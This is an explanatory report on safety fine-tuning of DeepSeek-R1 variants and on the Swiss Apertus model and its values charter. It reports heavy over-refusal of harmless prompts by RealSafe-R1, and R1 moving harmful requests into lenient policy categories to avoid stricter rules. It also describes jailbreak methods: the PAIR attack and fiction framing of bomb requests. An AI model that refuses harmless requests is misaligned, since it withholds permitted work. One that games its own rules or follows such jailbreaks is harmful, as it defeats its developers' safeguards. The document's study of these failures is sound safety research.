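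The reported figures do not include an over-refusal rate. The tests of general ability, which The AI Track lists as MMLU, GSM8K and C-Eval, would not reveal over-refusal because they consist of exam questions and school maths. Nobody outside the project seems to have published a test of DeepSeek-R1-Safe, so the developers are the only source for all of these figures.

China Unicom's study shows what separate scores can reveal. Zhang, Lei and colleagues used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese test that includes questions a model is supposed to refuse. These are the refusal rates for three of DeepSeek's smaller models before any extra safety training:

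| Model | Discrimination | Violation of values | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23.9% | 87.6% | 60.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 27.9% | 88.7% | 62.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 19.8% | 81.2% | 55.1% |

The overall rates in the last column do not show that these models declined most questions about values and answered most of those about discrimination. The scores imply that discrimination made up about 43% of the questions and values about 57%.

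The 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to only 2% of the discrimination questions, even though it refused just a fifth of them. After China Unicom's extra training, refusals across the R1 models rose by about 18 percentage points and harmful replies fell by about 1.5 points. Most of the new refusals therefore replaced answers that the benchmark had not classed as harmful.

### China's rules for model output

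The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in China. Article 4 requires providers to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a university can study an uncensored model in its own laboratory. It is less clear whether posting weights for anyone to download counts as offering a service.

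The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It took effect on November 1, 2025, about six weeks after the launch of DeepSeek-R1-Safe. According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, a provider's test questions must cover 31 categories of risk. If more than 5% of a sample of training data is illegal or otherwise unacceptable, including content that breaches core socialist values, the provider has to clean the data before it can register the service.

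The regulator also checks models directly. Jackson cites a Financial Times report that officials asked models about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping to see whether their answers complied.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated several of these standards into English. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* says they reflect Chinese leaders' concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It adds that companies are rushing to develop new models and may not follow the standards closely. A model that passes the official tests could therefore be more restricted than many of the services people in China use.

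Some of the confusion over the word "safe" comes from translation. According to a note in CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, the Chinese word *ānquán*, which the README uses for DeepSeek-R1-Safe, can mean either safety or security. To a Chinese regulator, *ānquán* can include the security of the state, whereas an English reader seeing "Safe" in a model's name is more likely to think of bomb recipes and self-harm.

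### Legal compliance or censorship

The case for including political content starts from the law. A company that offers an R1 chatbot to the Chinese public has to meet the content rules. If every company had to do its own safety training, small ones would struggle to afford it and some would do it badly. A university that ignored the rules might produce a model that nobody in China could legally turn into a public service. Developers elsewhere also build other people's rules into their models, as Stanford did when it filtered Alpaca's output under OpenAI's usage policies. According to The AI Track, the academician Chen Chun presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe at its launch as a benchmark for trustworthy AI and linked it to China's goal of technological self-reliance.

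Critics call the political part censorship. Unlike a refusal to help make a weapon, which protects the people the weapon might hurt, a refusal to discuss the government's record protects the government, which also wrote the rule. Compliance with the law is a weak answer because the critics object to the law itself. People who run the weights in countries with no such law also get the refusals. University involvement may make matters worse by giving a state's restrictions a scientific label. This is one of several reasons to doubt that a university with a state's interests to serve can be a neutral developer.

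The original R1 already had such restrictions. Jackson cites an American report that DeepSeek suppressed more than 85% of responses about human rights, democracy, Taiwan or Hong Kong. DeepSeek-R1-Safe may have added relatively little political refusal, but the published results are not enough to tell.

If the developers published a separate score for each kind of content, a Chinese company could check whether the model met its legal duties, and a hospital elsewhere could check whether it refused dangerous medical requests, separately from whether it avoided political topics. Huawei said that the test covered 14 types of threat, so the team must have had most of these scores already. A charter in plain language, like the one behind Switzerland's Apertus, would also show readers which values the developers had chosen.

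The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, also defines safety broadly. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) uses the word to cover safety risks, value alignment and trustworthiness. The main SafeWork-R1 model starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but the laboratory also applied its method to the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It trained separate models, called verifiers, to assess safety, values and knowledge, then used their outputs as rewards in reinforcement learning. The values verifier covers topics such as freedom of the press, government transparency and stock market stability. The laboratory reports an average gain of 46.54% over the Qwen model on safety tests. It also publishes individual test results, which range from 65.3% to 92.0%.

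### RealSafe-R1: teaching a model to act on its own warnings

Academic groups began working on R1 several months before Zhejiang and Huawei's launch, using far fewer chips. Six researchers at Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang universities wrote *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and three of them were also affiliated with the company RealAI. The researchers noticed that R1 often recognised a dangerous request but helped anyway. For example, when asked how to hold a large event without alerting the police, R1 mentioned legal and ethical problems in its reasoning but recommended encrypted messages and private invitations in its answer.

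The team first considered giving R1 detailed safety policies and having it choose which one applied. But R1 sometimes avoided the stricter rules by placing a harmful request in a more lenient category. So the team collected only requests that a model should plainly refuse, and instructed R1 to look for risks while reasoning and to refuse clearly if it found an obvious one. After discarding every answer that did not refuse, the team had 10,000 examples with direct requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks.

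The team fine-tuned five of the smaller R1 models on these 15,000 examples, going through the data once. Because R1 had written the reasoning, the examples matched the style the smaller models had already learned. The team hoped this would preserve the models' ability at maths and coding.

The table compares each model before and after this training. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewriting a harmful prompt in response to the target's answers. The harm score runs from 0 to 1. The harmless prompts are the 250 in *XSTest*, and the table counts only full refusals.

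| Model size | PAIR harm score, before | After | Harmless prompts refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.48 | 0.02 | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| 7B | 0.61 | 0.11 | 8.4% | 88.8% |
| 8B | 0.71 | 0.25 | 6.8% | 35.6% |
| 14B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| 32B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 4.8% | 18.8% |

The models became much harder to attack, but they also refused far more harmless requests. The 7B model refused 222 of the 250 harmless requests, and even the 32B model refused to say how best to "execute a risky plan". The paper calls the increase "slight" and the cases "occasional", but its own figures contradict this. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the increase probably occurred because all 15,000 training examples ended in a refusal, so the models never practised telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The model card for *RealSafe-R1-7B* lists a refusal rate of 99.78% on malicious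 requests, but that figure means much less because the model also refuses most harmless ones.

The claim about general ability is better supported. The 32B model's average over five tests rose from 69.7 to 70.3, but the whole gain came from TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The average over the other four tests fell from 71.0 to 69.9, with the largest drop in competition maths. A loss of about one point is still worth accepting for the added resistance to attacks.

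### STAR-1: a thousand examples

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) came from the University of California, Santa Cruz, with co-authors at Google and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The team used safety policies, which the RealSafe team had decided against, and filtered heavily to remove bad reasoning. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, provided funding, and a US research programme and Microsoft supported the computing.

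The STAR-1 team gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 existing sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm, privacy and intellectual property, and wrote a policy for each one, drawing on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. STAR-1 therefore reflects American companies' rules much as DeepSeek-R1-Safe reflects Chinese law, although STAR-1's categories do not include criticism of a government.

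R1 received each instruction with the relevant policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o then gave each example separate scores out of ten for safety, for using only the relevant rules, and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples (6%) got full marks on all three.

To choose the final 1,000, the team removed examples from over-represented groups. Let pₛ be the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source as example x, and p꜀ the share in the same category. If both shares are at least average, the example's discard score is

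P(x) = pₛ × p꜀

The team repeatedly removed the example with the highest score. Suppose 2,000 examples remain, with 400 from example x's source and 500 in its category. The score for x is the source's share multiplied by the category's share, or 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the category held only 200 examples, its share would be 10%, below the average of 12.5% for eight categories. The score would then be zero, and x would be protected however common its source was.

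Training an 8B model on the resulting data took 45 minutes on eight A5000 chips, which are well within reach of a university lab. The 8B model's average safety rate on four tests rose from 55.7% to 94.6%. The 7B model went from 45.4% to 93.3%, and the 32B model from 68.4% to 96.1%. Average reasoning scores fell by one to three points in four of the five models and rose by 1.3 points in the largest.

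The data set's small size does not explain its success, because the 7B model reached a safety rate of only 83.9% when the team trained it on 1,000 examples with middling marks. SafeChain, an earlier data set of 40,000 examples, got it to 70.6%. The written reasoning also mattered, especially for small models. Without it, the 1.5B model's safety rate was 54.1%, compared with 90.3% for the full version, while the 8B model lost only five points.

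STAR-1 also caused over-refusal. To reduce it, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones and added 915 of them to the training data. The share of harmless *XSTest* prompts that the models accepted, averaged over two models, rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. The safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. A user might well accept that tradeoff, since the original version wrongly refused almost a third of these prompts.

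### Why copying safe answers often fails

Both projects had to discard or control much of what R1 wrote. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025), a later Tsinghua study with Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, examined why. The researchers combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected R1's answers to the resulting 4,000 prompts. They used a safety classifier to remove dangerous answers and trained four models on 1,000 of the rest, plus 100 harmless examples. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, published the work in July 2026.

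One might expect a model trained on 1,000 safe answers to become safe. But the success rate of PAIR attacks, averaged over the four models, only fell from 76% to 63%. The team found five faults in the reasoning behind R1's answers:

- **Lack of safety awareness:** R1 never notices that the request is harmful.
- **Strong vacillation:** it notices, but considers helping anyway.
- **Weak vacillation:** it rejects the harmful part but considers playing along with the rest of the prompt.
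- **Harmful additions:** it gives away dangerous details while explaining the problem.
- **Inconsistency:** its answer contradicts its conclusion.

Weak vacillation mattered most. Suppose a prompt asks for bomb-making instructions in the style of a detective story. In its reasoning, R1 rules out giving the instructions but considers writing the scene. That reasoning contains nothing dangerous, so the classifier lets it through. As the classifier removed the other faults, the share of examples with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. A small model trained on them learns to go along with the attacker's story, and it may be less reliable than R1 at leaving out the harmful part.

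To test this explanation, the team trained the 7B model on three sets of 250 examples. Removing the other four faults from the filtered data brought no improvement. When they removed weak vacillation as well, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 21%. This is good evidence that weak vacillation was a cause, because the number of examples stayed the same. But cleaning the data this way would have left only 6.6% of it.

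The team changed R1's prompt, instructing it to check first for illegal or unethical aims, refuse at once if it found any, and not consider other ways to fulfil the request, even in fiction. PAIR attacks on models trained on the resulting answers succeeded only 13% of the time. This is not very surprising, since jailbreaks often rely on fiction and R1 had been told to ignore it. The models might also be less helpful to novelists with honest requests.

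The training answers didn't need long reasoning. Training on GPT-4o's answers, with about 150 tokens of reasoning, made the models about as safe as training on R1's answers of roughly 400 tokens. Training on refusals without any reasoning made a 7B model no safer and cut the 32B model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 92.2% to 52.2%. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models need training examples that give a reason for refusing.

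Including the 100 harmless examples also cut a 7B model's refusal rate on harmless test prompts from as high as 54.7% to between 6.7% and 12%, depending on the kind of reasoning. RealSafe-R1 could probably have avoided much of its over-refusal this way with little extra effort.

### The released models side by side

Zhang, Loye and colleagues compared the published RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 models with their own. All started from the same DeepSeek models, so differences between models of the same size should come mainly from the safety training. The attack figures combine results on 50 harmful questions in three forms: unaltered, rewritten to be persuasive, and rewritten by PAIR.

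| Model | Safety examples | Attacks that succeeded | PAIR attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 7B | 1,000 | 18.7% | 42% | 34.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 7B | 15,000 | 3.3% | 8% | 36.0% |
| New method 7B | 1,000 | 6.7% | 12% | 6.7% |
| STAR-1 32B | 1,000 | 19.3% | 46% | 12.4% |
| RealSafe-R1 32B | 15,000 | 5.3% | 12% | 16.0% |
| New method 32B | 1,000 | 3.3% | 8% | 7.3% |

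STAR-1's weakness against PAIR is clear at both sizes. Its own paper reported a 96.1% safety rate for the 32B model, but none of its four tests used an attack that adapts to the model's replies. RealSafe-R1 and the new method differ by five of 150 answers at 7B and three at 32B, which is too few to settle which is safer.

The new method had an advantage on the over-refusal test because its 100 harmless training examples came from *XSTest*, the same source as the 150 harmless test prompts. The team kept the two sets separate, but the model had been trained on the same kind of question.

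The two over-refusal rates reported for RealSafe-R1 7B are hard to reconcile. Its developers found that it refused 222 of the 250 harmless prompts in *XSTest* (88.8%), while the later study found that it refused 54 of 150 (36%). The choice of prompts cannot explain the difference, because even if the model had refused all of the other 100, the total would be only 154. The teams must have run the model differently, counted refusals differently or used different versions of it. The table's rows can still be usefully compared because one team tested all six models in the same way, but the exact rates are less certain. DeepSeek-R1-Safe has had even less outside checking.

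There is little sign that people use these smaller models outside research. The release page, UCSC-VLAA's *STAR1-R1-Distill-7B*, showed 243 downloads of the 1,000-example data set. It also offers the larger set of 41,000 examples, the 915 harmless examples and all five models, so other researchers can repeat or change the training. The terms could deter companies, because Wang and colleagues released the data and code for non-commercial research. Zhang, Loye and colleagues, however, list the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

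## Apertus: a Swiss public model and the values written into it

Two Swiss universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, trained Apertus from scratch and published the values they wanted it to follow. They released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) on September 2, 2025, under a licence that allows commercial use. The university groups that adapted DeepSeek-R1 had less control, because they could change only the last stage of its training and never saw most of the data used to train it.

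Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the technical report *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training both on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. For fine-tuning, they also built about 46,000 examples in Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers. The release is fully open and includes the training code, the intermediate versions of the models and the scripts for rebuilding the data.

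The main training run of the 70B model took about six million GPU-hours on Alps, the public supercomputer at CSCS, not counting failures and a slow start. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $12 million, more than four times the bill for Olmo 3. CSCS granted the universities the computing time, so they did not have to raise this money.

Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss government, is the project's strategic partner. The technical report thanks Swisscom but lists no author from the company. The authors come from EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS and several other research institutions, plus two advisers from the law firm Vischer. The project's website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, links Swisscom's name to an AI platform it offers to businesses. The universities therefore designed and trained the model on chips supplied by a public centre, and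 Swisscom's visible role is commercial.

### Filtering the training data

Most of the text came from the web. A website's owner can ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually check them only at the moment of crawling. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2023, its articles from 2015 would still be in older collections. The Apertus team applied the newer rules to the older pages:

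1. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large web collections, and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
2. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. If the file blocked any crawler on a list that included those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Common Crawl, they removed the site's blocked content from every year since 2013.
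4. If they could not find a file, they kept the text.

Excluding sites that had opted out removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. The Apertus team honored more opt-outs than is usual, but still assumed consent from publishers who had not opted out. They did not check sites outside the top two million, and an article copied to another site could stay in the data even if the original publisher had opted out.

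*Apertus*, an article from USI, the university in Lugano, goes too far in describing the model as relying "solely on verified and authorised documents", because the filter looked for objections and did not collect permissions or check facts.

To remove personal data, the team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. Data of this kind is easy to find automatically because its format is predictable. The search did not cover names or home addresses, and the team skipped it for code and maths, where it produced too many false positives.

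The Apertus team also trained classifiers in nine languages to detect toxic pages, and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language. They preferred to filter early because anyone with the weights can undo later safety training. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, however, removing every doubtful page made the models less safe, which is a reason for caution here. The Apertus filter was much milder, and the team did not test its effect on safety separately.

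### Making the model forget exact wording

A model can memorise a passage and repeat it word for word, which creates problems with both copyright and privacy. To prevent this, the team used a version of an existing method called Goldfish loss. Normally a model learns to predict every token in its training text. With Goldfish loss, it learns nothing from about one token in 50:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

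Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the training loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count.

A fixed rule selects which tokens to skip based on the 50 tokens before each one. A passage that appears 100 times therefore has the same gaps every time, and the model has to fill them in to reproduce the passage. A 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model filled each one correctly half the time, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in 1,000 attempts.

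To test this, the team inserted passages from out-of-copyright books into the training data, some once and others up to 128 times. They then gave the finished model the beginning of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. On a scale where 1 is a complete match, the 70B model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times.

The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, the model closely reproduced 22, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Many copies of these works appear on the web with different line breaks. Changing a single token among the preceding 50 can move the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens hidden in another. Popular song lyrics and widely copied news stories could have the same problem, and their owners might object.

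### The EU AI Act and the price of compliance

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train face further duties, because the Act presumes they pose a systemic risk. The Apertus team estimates that training the 70B model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations, about two-thirds of that threshold.

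In his slides, Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, marks Apertus as compliant with Article 53 of the EU AI Act and models from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as non-compliant. This is the developers' own judgement, and the comparison leaves out other fully open models such as Olmo. The project's website now makes a more modest claim than it used to. An earlier version, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, had a section headed "Compliant at Scale" and described the model as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements". The current site says "Responsible at Scale" and does not mention the Act there.

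In August 2026, an outside review, AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), graded the data summary for the newer version of the model. The lab gave the whole summary 87 for transparency and 84 for usefulness, but gave the general information section only 48 for clarity. These grades measure the quality of the summary, not whether the training data complied with copyright law.

The team also checked the licences of its post-training data and removed any data whose licence barred commercial use. They fine-tuned an early 8B model on both the unfiltered and filtered versions of the Tülu 3 data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the average over 13 scores fell by 5.8%, but the averages they quote are identical to the results of a single test. Averaging all 13 scores gives 46.6% without filtering and 43.5% with it. The drop came from the two MMLU scores, and the average of the other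 11 hardly changed. Filtering may therefore have reduced general ability less than the team thought.

### The Swiss AI Charter

The team wrote its own rules, the Swiss AI Charter, for questions on which people's values differ. The charter has 11 articles and is a little over two pages long. Some articles would suit almost any assistant, such as those on accuracy, preventing harm and being clear that the user is talking to an AI. Others draw on Swiss political traditions, including neutrality, federalism and consensus. Under Article 7, on collective decisions, the model should prefer consensus over "winner-take-all outcomes", local solutions over central ones, and gradual change over radical change.

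The team drafted the Charter itself, then showed 163 Swiss residents the full text of each article and asked how far chatbots should follow it. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article against giving licensed professional advice. The sample size is a little unclear, because several results are 0.5%, which is less than one person out of 163.

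The survey can't fully support Hernández-Cano and colleagues' conclusion that the Charter "captures shared Swiss values". Few people anywhere would reject accuracy or courtesy, and without respondents from other countries, the survey can't show which values are particularly Swiss. Respondents rated whole articles, so they couldn't accept one clause and reject another. When they ranked the articles by importance, they put verified facts and sound reasoning at the top and collective decision-making, the most recognisably Swiss article, near the bottom.

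The team plans to open the Charter to revision by other institutions and the public. So far the public has approved a finished text but has not helped write one.

### How a model judge applies the Charter

After supervised fine-tuning, the team collected about 453,000 prompts for preference training and treated 16% of them as controversial. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted most of the prompts by how much a good answer would depend on the reader's ideology. The team then added prompts from two other collections to the controversial group. Volunteers at the two universities had labelled 800 prompts by hand, and Qwen matched their labels 73% of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the prompts.

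A ready-made reward model scored the answers to ordinary prompts. For controversial prompts, Qwen3-32B was given the whole Charter, then a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation. The score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one. If it gave 60% to 8, 30% to 9 and 10% to 7, the score would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.2. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs to refine their order.

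To check the judge, the team had Qwen make a good answer worse in steps, then looked at whether the judge's scores fell accordingly. The instructions for making answers worse list typos, wrong facts, bad logic and missing parts, but not taking sides, ignoring minority views or any other breach of the Charter's political clauses. The check can therefore show that the judge recognises a bad answer, but it provides little evidence about whether the judge can recognise political neutrality.

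The scores then went into a method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which three of the project's researchers had helped develop. Direct preference optimization, which the Tülu team used, learns only that one answer is better than another and can make both less likely. QRPO gives each answer its own target. The team had Apertus write ten answers to every prompt, and let q be the share of those ten that score no higher than the answer in question. The loss is

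L = ( q − b log Z − b log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] )²

where Z = b(e^(1/b) − 1)

As before, π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. The constant b is 5 divided by the answer's length in tokens, and averaged about 0.03.

With b = 0.03, b log Z is 0.895. If an answer scores at least as well as all ten, q is 1, and the loss reaches zero when b log(π/π₀) = 0.105. The model would then be about 33 times as likely as the frozen copy to write that answer. The target ratio drops to 1.2 when q is 0.9 and to about one twenty-fourth when q is 0.8. QRPO therefore rewards the very best answers and discourages nearly all the others. In practice, training makes small changes and stops well short of these targets. The team found QRPO about as good as direct preference optimization for the 8B model and better for the 70B one.

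### A contested question, step by step

The team gives a prompt about how the Russian conflict could end as an example of a sensitive question. Under the team's procedure, models from Meta and Alibaba would write answers, some in the voice of an invented person and some in a voice based on the Charter. Apertus would add ten answers of its own.

The Charter offers some support for two possible answers about the war in Ukraine. The first says that Russia should withdraw because its invasion broke international law. The second describes a ceasefire, a negotiated settlement and a full withdrawal, explains what each side would give up, and recommends none of them. Clause 3.8 separates defending fundamental rights from taking a "contested partisan" position, and the first answer could count as a defence of rights. But more of the text supports the second answer, since clause 3.7 warns against taking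 sides too soon, clause 3.9 favours compromises that preserve everyone's dignity, and clause 7.1 favours consensus.

Suppose the judge gives the first answer 7.2 and the second 8.2, and that eight of Apertus's own answers score below 7.2 while the other two fall in between. The first answer then has a q of 0.8 and the second a q of 1. If the team trained on both, QRPO would aim to make the second 33 times as likely and the first 24 times less likely. The model would learn one kind of answer over the other because of a one-point difference on a nine-point scale, from a judge that gave no reasons.

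The second answer treats the return of Ukrainian territory as one option among several, so many Ukrainians would not consider it neutral, though many Swiss diplomats would.

### Neutral or Swiss

The Charter uses "neutrality" in the Swiss sense of a mediator who keeps talking to both sides. Anyone who thinks one side is plainly right will see that as a stance too. The Charter's preference for gradual change is even harder to call neutral, because it suits people who are fairly content with existing institutions. A campaigner who wants fossil fuels gone in five years would reasonably object to it.

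The developers have been open about this. Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, told USI that the aim was for answers to "align with the principles of Swiss democracy". The recommended system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, tells Apertus to emphasise consensus-building and federalism. LM Studio's *apertus 2509*, a version for personal computers, includes these instructions by default. Users outside Switzerland can delete the prompt, but they would have to retrain the model to remove the values trained into it.

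The Apertus team collected Swiss court decisions, parliamentary debates and websites, but left them out of pretraining to keep that stage "as neutral as possible". This may have weakened the model's knowledge of Switzerland. On the team's own test of Swiss geography, history, politics and daily life, the 70B Apertus scored 67.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3%.

The use of Qwen complicates the description of Apertus as a Swiss model. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is subject to China's content rules, and Qwen helped to pick out the controversial questions and judged which answers best fitted Swiss constitutional values. Its instructions came from the Charter, but its training at Alibaba may also have affected its judgments. The team reports no test for bias on subjects such as Taiwan, where that training would be most likely to matter. By May 2026 Schlag was describing "a diversity of strong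 open-weight AI models" as judges, which should reduce the influence of any single company.

A charter also doesn't remove the biases a model picks up from the web. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems. The technical report's results are consistent with this finding. The 70B Apertus scored 67.4% on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, below Olmo 2 32B (76.6%) and Llama 3.3 70B (72.0%).

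Apertus is best described as a Swiss model with published values. Publishing them lets critics object to a specific clause, such as 7.6, which they cannot do with the unexplained "core values" behind DeepSeek-R1-Safe. There is no measurement of how far the Charter changed the model. The main evaluations cover knowledge, skills, bias and harmful requests, but do not compare the model's answers to contested questions before and after training on the Charter.

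### How capable and how safe

The team compared Apertus with fully open models, including Olmo 2 and the European project EuroLLM, and with open-weight models from larger companies. The last column gives the average score on six tests that the team did not use while making its decisions.

| Model | MMLU | Following instructions (IFEval) | Coding and maths | Cultural knowledge | Unused tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
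| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 75.2 | 54.4 | 61.5 | 51.4 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 77.9 | 86.0 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 65.3 | 72.8 | 53.0 | 57.0 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 69.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86.6 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 66.8 | 64.9 |

In this table, Olmo 2 leads in everything except cultural knowledge, with less than half of Apertus's parameters and much less training data. SmolLM3, a fully open model with only three billion parameters, also did better than Apertus at coding and maths (58.5). These results are hard to reconcile with Hernández-Cano and colleagues' description of Apertus as "the leading fully open LLM today". Apertus has a stronger claim in languages. It had the best cultural knowledge of the fully open models, and it translated Romansh better than Llama 3.3 70B.

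The team suggests that one reason for Apertus's weak results in coding and maths is that, unlike most of the rival models, it had not gone through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The 70B model also did not show the usual improvement near the end of pretraining, when developers reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The team suspects that the rate had been too low before then, but the schedule was too tight to try other values. CSCS could provide thousands of chips, but the university group was training at this scale for the first time and had little chance to learn from a failed attempt.

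For safety, the team used HarmBench's harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreaks that people had written. Lower figures are better:

| Model | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 10.3% | 36.2% |
| Olmo 2 32B | 9.7% | 25.1% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13.1% | 10.1% |

Apertus handled plain requests about as well as Olmo 2 and much better than Llama, but jailbreaks often worked on it. The training data may be part of the reason. Apertus's list of fine-tuning data includes only one of the three safety data sets in Tülu 3, CoCoNot, and omits the two that contain jailbreak-style prompts.

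The team chose not to train Apertus to resist jailbreaks. It argued that anyone with the weights can remove such training, so whoever runs the model should add filters instead. This reasoning makes sense for an attacker who downloads the model, but less so for someone typing into a public chatbot, who can't alter the weights. A town council or small newspaper that hosts Apertus may not know that it needs filters, or may not be able to afford good ones.

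The team says it wanted to balance safety with usefulness, but the tests do not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. A multilingual safety test gave similar results in all 12 of its languages, which is encouraging, but the training data includes 1,811 languages. In manual checks, Apertus usually did not confirm false medical claims, but it was less reliable in less common languages. People who speak those languages have fewer other models to choose from, so the weakness may affect some of the users Apertus was meant to serve best.

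The developers also asked a jailbroken copy of the model for help with improvised chemical, biological and other weapons. The answers were no more useful than easily available sources, and the developers found no reason to delay the release. They ran all of these tests themselves, whereas a separate ETH Zurich lab checked the scores of Abu Dhabi's K2-Think.

### Complaints and the team's answers

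Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* compared Apertus with Meta's Llama 3 from 2024, so the model was already more than a year behind at launch. Herzog (2025), in *Apertus*, reports that by December critics were pointing to its mistakes and experts were replying that it needed time. *Apertus 1.5*, by Liip, a Swiss software company that builds on the model, calls instruction following "a clear weak spot" of the first version, and the IFEval scores support this.

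The technical report warned against deploying Apertus without "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". Schlag, quoted in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5*, responds to comparisons with commercial chatbots by saying that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and is meant as a foundation for others to build on. This is a fair reply to someone who expected a Swiss ChatGPT, but it is less convincing to a developer choosing a foundation, because Olmo 2 was available with equally open data and better scores on most English tests.

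### Apertus 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026, in the same two sizes. Martin Jaggi, an EPFL professor who helps lead the project, described it as an update based on feedback, not an entirely new model. It can read images, has an optional reasoning mode, and is better at following instructions and using software tools. Audio input is experimental. Liip reports that it can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as the first version.

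The announcement says much less about safety than about new abilities. It gives no results for harmful requests, jailbreaks or over-refusal, and does not say whether the team still thinks filters are the host's job. Images and audio give attackers new ways to disguise a request, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to the new version.

Public institutions still do most of the work. Swisscom (2025) said at the first launch that researchers and engineers from CSCS, ETH Zurich and EPFL would update the model regularly. The first major update came almost 11 months later, and in between the team released 16 smaller models called Apertus Mini. CSCS now hosts Apertus 1.5 for Swiss academics (CSCS, 2026). Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) introduces a free-standing hosted version for the general public.

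Users have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 modified versions. These counts are better evidence of real use than downloads are. Singapore's SEA-LION project has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, which suggests that a Swiss model can be a useful base for people with other priorities.

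Most known uses of Apertus in Switzerland are ones where confidentiality or openness matters more than having the strongest model. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs it in the newsroom to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. EPFL researchers have used it in MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models.

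In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. Anchisi (2026) reports in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that the partnership gives the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. The team had spent a year improving a public model without such feedback.

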